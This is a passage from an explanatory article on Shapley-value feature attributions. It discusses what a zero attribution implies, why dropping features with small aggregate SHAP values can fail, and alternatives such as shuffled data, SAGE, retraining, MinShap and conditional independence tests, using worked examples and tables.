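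Enouen and Liu therefore advise anyone interested in a feature's overall importance to look at its attribution as a function of the input, for example by checking whether the attribution's variance is above zero. Here the variance is 1/2. This advice answers people who take a zero for one applicant as a fact about the whole model, but not the critics, because they define relevance for a single prediction, and x₁ is relevant at 1/4 too.

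The example is easier to interpret than the critics' models because its features don't interact. x₁ adds the same amount to every coalition, so a zero can only mean that the value 1/4 has the same effect as the average value. To test whether attributions can be read this simply, Enouen and Liu suggest training a model that adds up a separate function of each feature and comparing its accuracy with the original's. On a dataset of hourly bike rentals, the additive model left 17.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. On photographs of 200 bird species, it identified 33.2% correctly, compared with 65.0%. Interactions clearly matter in both cases, so a zero could also come from positive and negative contributions cancelling out.

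### What a reader may infer

The disagreement is about what a person is entitled to conclude from a zero. If a feature receives exactly zero under the sufficiency test, an applicant can conclude that changing this feature alone would not have changed the decision. An ordinary Shapley zero means only that the feature's effects average to zero over the chosen background, which few applicants would guess. In the two-feature model, x₁ receives an ordinary zero, yet changing it from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1 + 2α.

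The critics' examples describe a real hazard only if readers take a zero to mean that they can ignore the feature. The size of that hazard depends on how often relevant features receive zero in the models people use. The study of fraud analysts described earlier doesn't show how readers interpret a zero, because participants saw only the four largest attributions.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could show people complete explanations that include zeros and ask them to predict what happens when a feature changes, alone or together with others. The right answers can be computed from the model. Researchers could compare ordinary attributions with those from the sufficiency test, and check whether a one-sentence explanation of what a zero means prevents most mistakes. They should also ask participants which features counted against the decision, since the sufficiency test would probably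 do worse on that question.

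## Using attributions to find features that carry no information

Analysts often want to know whether they can delete a whole column from their data, which is a broader question than whether a feature receives zero in one person's explanation. A bank could stop collecting an item that doesn't help its predictions, and a medical researcher may want to know which measurements are unrelated to a disease. Many analysts look for such columns by averaging Shapley attributions over a dataset.

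### Constant, unused and redundant features

Besides being constant or unused, a feature can be redundant, which means it adds no information about the target (the quantity the model is meant to predict) beyond what the other features provide. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ, where Y is the target, Xⱼ is the feature and X₋ⱼ is all the other features.

You can tell whether a feature is constant by looking at its column in the data. Whether it is unused depends on the model, and whether it is redundant depends on how the features relate to the target. A constant feature is always redundant in the data at hand, but a neural network may still give it a large weight. A model can also use a redundant feature, or ignore one that would improve its predictions.

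*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of a dataset that records height in both centimetres and inches. A model may learn to use only one of these columns. The other column then receives zero for everyone under marginal filling, even though it holds the same information.

Each height column is redundant because the other one is there. Deleting either loses no information, but deleting both removes height from the data, so an analyst should delete redundant columns one at a time and check the rest again after each deletion.

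A SHAP calculation uses the model and the input columns but not the target. If someone replaced the target with random numbers after training, every attribution would stay the same. Attributions alone can therefore show at most that a model doesn't use a feature.

Concluding that an unused feature is redundant requires assuming that the model is good. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that the best possible predictor leaves a feature unused exactly when the feature is redundant, provided that the target is a function of the features plus independent noise and that no feature is an exact function of the others. The second condition excludes the two height columns. Without the noise assumption, the result can fail. Suppose one feature sets the average of the target and another sets only its spread.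 The best prediction of the average ignores the second feature, but that feature still carries information about how far off the prediction may be.

### Dropping features with small aggregate SHAP values

The aggregate SHAP value of feature j over m explained inputs is

(|φ₁ⱼ| + |φ₂ⱼ| + … + |φₘⱼ|) / m,

where φᵢⱼ is the feature's attribution for input i. Taking absolute values prevents attributions for different people from cancelling. If income adds 20 points for half of the applicants and subtracts 20 for the other half, its aggregate value is 20. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) follows the usual procedure, which is to rank the features by this number and keep the top k.

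Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten recent scientific papers that use these values. One, on physiological age, selected the top 20 of 48 measurements, and another, on wastewater treatment, the top 4 of 32. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that scientists often mention deleting features this way but are careful about doing it, and mostly use the ranking to decide what to study further.

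The cutoffs are arbitrary. One of the ten papers, on alcohol misuse, counted a feature as significant if its aggregate value was at least twice the average over all features. Under this rule, adding useless columns can make other features count as significant. If ten features have aggregate values that sum to 10, the cutoff is 2. Adding ten columns that the model ignores halves the average, so the cutoff falls to 1.

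### Zero on every row for a feature the model needs

The practice isn't safe even when the aggregate value is exactly zero, the case Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked about. A dataset with three equally likely rows shows why. The table gives a model's output for each combination of two features, with the attributions under marginal filling.

| Input | In the data | Output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
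|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | no | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | no | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The base value is 0, the average of the model's outputs 1, −1 and 0. For the input (0, 0) with only feature 1 present, marginal filling takes feature 2 from the three rows, where it is 0 twice and 1 once. The value is (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so feature 1 contributes −1 if it comes first. With only feature 2 present, the value is (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0. Adding feature 1 raises it to 1, so feature 1 contributes 1 if it comes second. Feature 1's average contribution is therefore zero. For (1, 0) the signs are reversed, and for (2, 1) every contribution is zero.

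Feature 1 therefore has an aggregate value of 0, and feature 2 has an aggregate value of 2/3. An analyst who trusted these numbers would wrongly delete feature 1. Only feature 1 separates the first two rows, and without it the best prediction is 0 for every row. The analyst could safely delete feature 2, since feature 1 alone identifies each row.

A statistical check of the ranking would not catch the mistake. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) provides tests of whether the top-ranked features would stay on top if the sampling were repeated. In this example the calculation is exact, so repeating it would give the same wrong ranking.

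The cause is the model's outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 1), inputs that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their own examples with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. They divided the inputs into a grid, required feature 1 to receive zero in every cell that contains data, and used the program to find the outputs that made the model depend on feature 1 as much as possible. In their main example, the data form a ring. Their smallest example is a grid of nine cells, four of which contain data.

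Ordinary training isn't designed to make a model's outputs cancel in this way, so cancellation should rarely produce an exact zero on every row unless a dishonest developer arranges it. Partial cancellation is a bigger concern because it can lower a useful feature's ranking even when the outputs don't cancel exactly.

### Shuffling the columns first

The remedy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose is to scramble the data. The analyst shuffles each column independently, computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows with the same rows as background, and averages their absolute values. The model stays as it was. In the three-row example, (0, 1) and (1, 1) each make up 1/9 of the scrambled combinations, so feature 1 has an aggregate value of (3 + 3)/9 = 2/3. (With so few rows, one shuffle in three leaves the data unchanged, so a small dataset needs several shuffles.)

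Their Theorem 6 justifies this. A feature receives zero for every combination of values that scrambling can produce if and only if the model's output never depends on it over those combinations. One direction is the dummy property. With two features, the other direction has a short proof. Write v₁(x₁) and v₂(x₂) for the values of the coalitions that contain only feature 1 or only feature 2. If feature 1 receives zero, then

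f(x₁, x₂) = v(∅) + v₂(x₂) − v₁(x₁).

1. Suppose this holds for every combination. Keep x₁ fixed and average both sides over the background's values of x₂. The left side becomes v₁(x₁), by definition.
2. So v₁(x₁) = v(∅) + c − v₁(x₁), where c is the average of v₂. Hence v₁(x₁) equals (v(∅) + c)/2 for every x₁.
3. Nothing on the right side of the first equation now depends on x₁, so f doesn't either.

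Step 1 requires the equation to hold for every pairing of x₁ with x₂. In the three-row data, x₁ = 0 occurs only with x₂ = 0, so the proof fails at this step.

The general proof writes the attribution as Af − Bf, where Af is the weighted average of the coalition values that include feature i, and Bf is the same average for coalitions without it. Bf cannot depend on xᵢ. If the attribution is zero everywhere, Af equals Bf, so Af doesn't depend on xᵢ either. It remains to show that f itself doesn't. The operation A turns functions that ignore xᵢ into functions that ignore xᵢ, so this follows if A is invertible, at least when the number of possible inputs is finite. (The infinite case takes an extra step.)

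The hard part is proving that A is invertible. Each coalition's value comes from an averaging operation that has no further effect when repeated, so its eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. When features are dependent, the order of these operations matters, so one can't simply add their eigenvalues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a result from Lie theory to find a basis in which all the operations are triangular matrices, whose eigenvalues lie on the diagonal and can be added. The full coalition leaves f unchanged and has a weight of 1/d, so every eigenvalue of A is at least 1/d, which makes A invertible.

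The theorem covers only values that occur in the data. Shuffling a constant column doesn't change it, so the bank whose past applicants all live in its home country would still get zero for country of residence, whatever weight that feature has in its network. The test also misses some columns that an analyst could delete. Feature 2 in the example is redundant in the real data but has an aggregate value of 8/9 on the scrambled data.

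### How much a small value guarantees

In practice, aggregate values are small but seldom exactly zero. Theorem 11 applies to models with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's aggregate value on the scrambled data is at most ε, then there is a function that ignores the feature and whose mean squared difference from the model is less than d²ε.

This is a weak guarantee. A function that always outputs 0.5 ignores every feature, and its mean squared difference from such a model is at most 0.25. With ten features the bound is 100ε, which is below 0.25 only if ε is below 0.0025. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.05 in the output would require a bound of 0.0025, and therefore an ε of 0.000025. Most analysts would readily drop a feature with an aggregate value of 0.001, but the theorem doesn't justify doing so.

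A step inside the proof gives a better bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first show that the mean squared difference is at most d² times the mean squared attribution, then replace the squares with absolute values, which are larger for numbers below 1. Suppose ten features are in use and one of them receives 0.01 or −0.01 on every scrambled row. The published bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is uninformative. The bound with squares is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1. An analyst who wants the guarantee is therefore better off averaging the squared attributions.

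The factor d² reflects the worst case. On scrambled data, when an effect depends on k features together, each of them receives 1/k of it. If a model never combines more than three features at a time, 9 can replace d².

All of this applies to scrambled data, and the error on real rows could be much larger. For example, ten copies of a yes-or-no feature that is yes half the time take only 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations of values. Only 1/512 of the scrambled rows match one of those two combinations, so the mean squared error on real rows could be up to 512 times the mean squared error on the scrambled data as a whole.

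Theorem 12 extends the guarantee to KernelSHAP, which estimates the attributions by regression. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the computed aggregate value and its limit with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't require KernelSHAP's estimates to be close to the exact Shapley values. But it covers only the plain regression, so an analyst with more than ten features should first turn off the selection step in the SHAP software.

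Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, and they say better methods exist. They wanted to make an already common practice sound. Someone who only wants to know whether the model uses a feature on scrambled data can skip the Shapley calculation, replace the feature's value in each shuffled row with another value from its column, and run the model again. Half the mean squared change in output equals the smallest mean squared error that a function ignoring the feature can achieve in approximating the model's output. This test takes two model runs per row.

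### Dividing credit and choosing features

Ranking features by their share of the credit can lead to a poor selection even when the attributions are correct. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer and colleagues (2021) use toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms behind Shapley's formula, which seem fair for dividing credit, may work against the goals of feature selection.

The symmetry axiom provides an easy example of this. Suppose one feature explains 10 units of the target's variance, the data contain a copy of it, and an unrelated feature explains another 4. If the value of a coalition is the variance it explains, the two identical features get 5 each by symmetry and the unrelated feature gets 4. An analyst who keeps the top two features keeps the identical pair and explains 10 units, although one of the pair and the unrelated feature would explain 14. With three identical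 features, each gets 3.33, so an analyst who keeps only the top feature keeps the unrelated one, which explains 4 units, instead of one that explains 10.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question the axioms on other grounds. They see no reason why a feature's importance in the full model should depend on every smaller model, or why importance should add up across features when they interact. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose replacing the axioms with the single requirement that a feature's importance be zero exactly when the feature is redundant, a requirement Shapley values don't meet.

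*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ is random, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise. X₁ and each noise term have variance 1. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the target. The table shows how much more of the target's variance each feature explains when it is added, for each possible order.

| Order of arrival | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
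|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average contribution is positive for both redundant features, X₁ and X₂. Zheng and Raskutti therefore replace the average with the minimum, which is zero for X₁ and X₂ and positive for X₃. Their method, MinShap, estimates the contributions by training models along a random sample of feature orders, and keeps a feature if its smallest contribution exceeds a threshold.

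### Methods made for finding useless columns

The right way to remove constant columns is to compute each column's variance and delete those where it is zero. A threshold above zero is risky because variance depends on the units (heights in metres have a variance 10,000 times smaller than heights in centimetres) and because rare values can matter a lot. The bankruptcy feature in the earlier example, which is 1 for 1% of people, has a variance of 0.0099 but adds 50 points of risk.

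BorutaShap and PowerShap compare each column's aggregate SHAP value with those of noise columns instead of using an arbitrary cutoff. BorutaShap adds a shuffled copy of every column, trains a model on the enlarged dataset and records which real columns have a higher aggregate value than every shuffled copy. It repeats this many times and keeps the columns that do so more often than expected by chance. PowerShap adds one column of random numbers, retrains the model repeatedly, and keeps the columns whose aggregate values reliably exceed the random column's.

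The repetition matters because a useless column will beat a single random one about half the time. It would have only a 2% chance of winning 15 or more of 20 independent comparisons. But comparisons on the same data are not independent. If a useless column happens to correlate with the target more strongly than 90% of random columns would, it will win about nine times in ten, however often the analyst repeats the test. BorutaShap partly protects against this by comparing each column with the best of many shuffled copies.

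Neither method checks for redundancy. If a model divides its weight between height in centimetres and height in inches, both columns score well above noise, so both methods keep them. That suits a scientist who wants every measurement related to a disease, but not someone who wants the shortest list of inputs.

Retraining tests redundancy directly. The analyst trains one model with all the features and another without the feature in question, then compares their errors on rows that weren't used to train either model. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It requires training one extra model per feature, and small differences in error can come from the randomness of training.

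Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the extra models are sometimes unnecessary. For squared error and the best possible predictor, the increase in error after retraining without the feature is half the increase from keeping the model and replacing the feature with values drawn from its distribution given the other features. Conditional filling needs the same distribution, which is just as hard to estimate here.

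*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which keeps Shapley's formula but also uses the target. For each row, SAGE starts from the average prediction and adds the row's features in random order, filling in the ones not yet added. A feature's credit is the reduction in prediction error when it is added, averaged over many rows and orders.

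With conditional filling, the best possible classifier and the usual logarithmic measure of error, a feature's contribution to a coalition is the information it adds about the target once the coalition's features are known. As with Gnasso's measure of importance, contributions can't cancel, so a feature with a SAGE value of zero must be redundant. But a redundant feature can have a nonzero value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.6 and a target that depends only on the first. The second feature is redundant but gets a positive SAGE value.

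In their experiments Covert and colleagues used marginal filling instead, and they acknowledge that SAGE then loses its link to information.

The three-row example shows how much the filling can matter. The table gives the results of several of the methods on this example, assuming the target equals the model's output on each row. SAGE and retraining use squared error.

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
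|---|---|---|
| Aggregate SHAP value, real rows | 0 | 0.67 |
| Aggregate SHAP value, scrambled data | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| SAGE, marginal filling | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| SAGE, conditional filling | 0.67 | 0 |
| Increase in error after retraining without it | 0.67 | 0 |

With marginal filling, SAGE gives feature 1 a negative value, as if it made the predictions worse. When only feature 1 is present, the model's outputs on the filled-in inputs average −1, 1 and 0 for rows whose targets are 1, −1 and 0, so the error rises from 0.67 to 2.67. SAGE's values can therefore still be distorted by the model's behaviour on impossible inputs, even though SAGE uses the target. Conditional filling and retraining both identify feature 2 as the redundant one.

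Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) found only limited evidence that SAGE, or a similar measure called Shapley effects, is a valid way to select features. They found no evidence on whether the selected features stay the same when the data change slightly.

Conditional independence tests start from the definition of redundancy. One version creates many artificial copies of a column by drawing its values from their distribution given the other features. The copies keep the column's relationship to the other features but have no further connection with the target. A redundant column has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 copies on a measure of association with the target.

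The generalised covariance measure (GCM) tests a feature without drawing copies. It predicts both the target and the feature from the other features, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It can miss a feature with a symmetric effect. If the target is x² and x is equally likely to be positive or negative, the errors are uncorrelated even though x determines the target.

SHAP-XRT applies the same kind of test to a single prediction. For one feature and one coalition, it fills in the absent features many times, both with the feature's actual value and without it, and tests whether the model's outputs differ by more than chance would explain. This gives a p-value for one step of a Shapley calculation. But it tests only the model's response to one input, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that the column is redundant.

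### A comparison on simulated data

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with retraining, GCM and the lasso on four simulated problems. Each had 3,000 rows and 20 features, eight or ten of which affected the target. They repeated each problem 100 times and used XGBoost, which is tree-based, for every method that needed a model. Retraining tended to keep useless features, and GCM tended to miss useful ones. The lasso did reasonably well only on the mostly linear problem. MinShap was more accurate overall than the other three.

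The next table shows how consistent each method was. The figures are the average overlap between the sets of features selected in two repetitions, where 1 means identical sets.

| Problem | MinShap | Retraining | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Interactions that switch on and off | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
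| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The lasso was the most consistent on the last three problems, where its accuracy was poor, so consistency isn't evidence of a good selection. Retraining did much better when Zheng and Raskutti ran it on many random halves of the data and kept the features it selected at least 80% of the time. It then roughly matched MinShap on three of the four problems but took much longer.

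MinShap assumes that a feature which adds nothing to some group of features also adds nothing to the full set, and these simulations mostly satisfy that assumption. Zheng and Raskutti derive it from a causal model in which the features and the target are the only variables. An example from Harel and colleagues shows how a hidden variable can violate it. Smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew gum, doctors recommend gum for earache, and the data record gum and earache but not smoking. Earache alone is unrelated to cancer, so its smallest contribution is zero and MinShap would drop it. But someone who chews gum without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, so earache does improve the prediction once gum is known. Retraining without earache would reveal this, given enough data.
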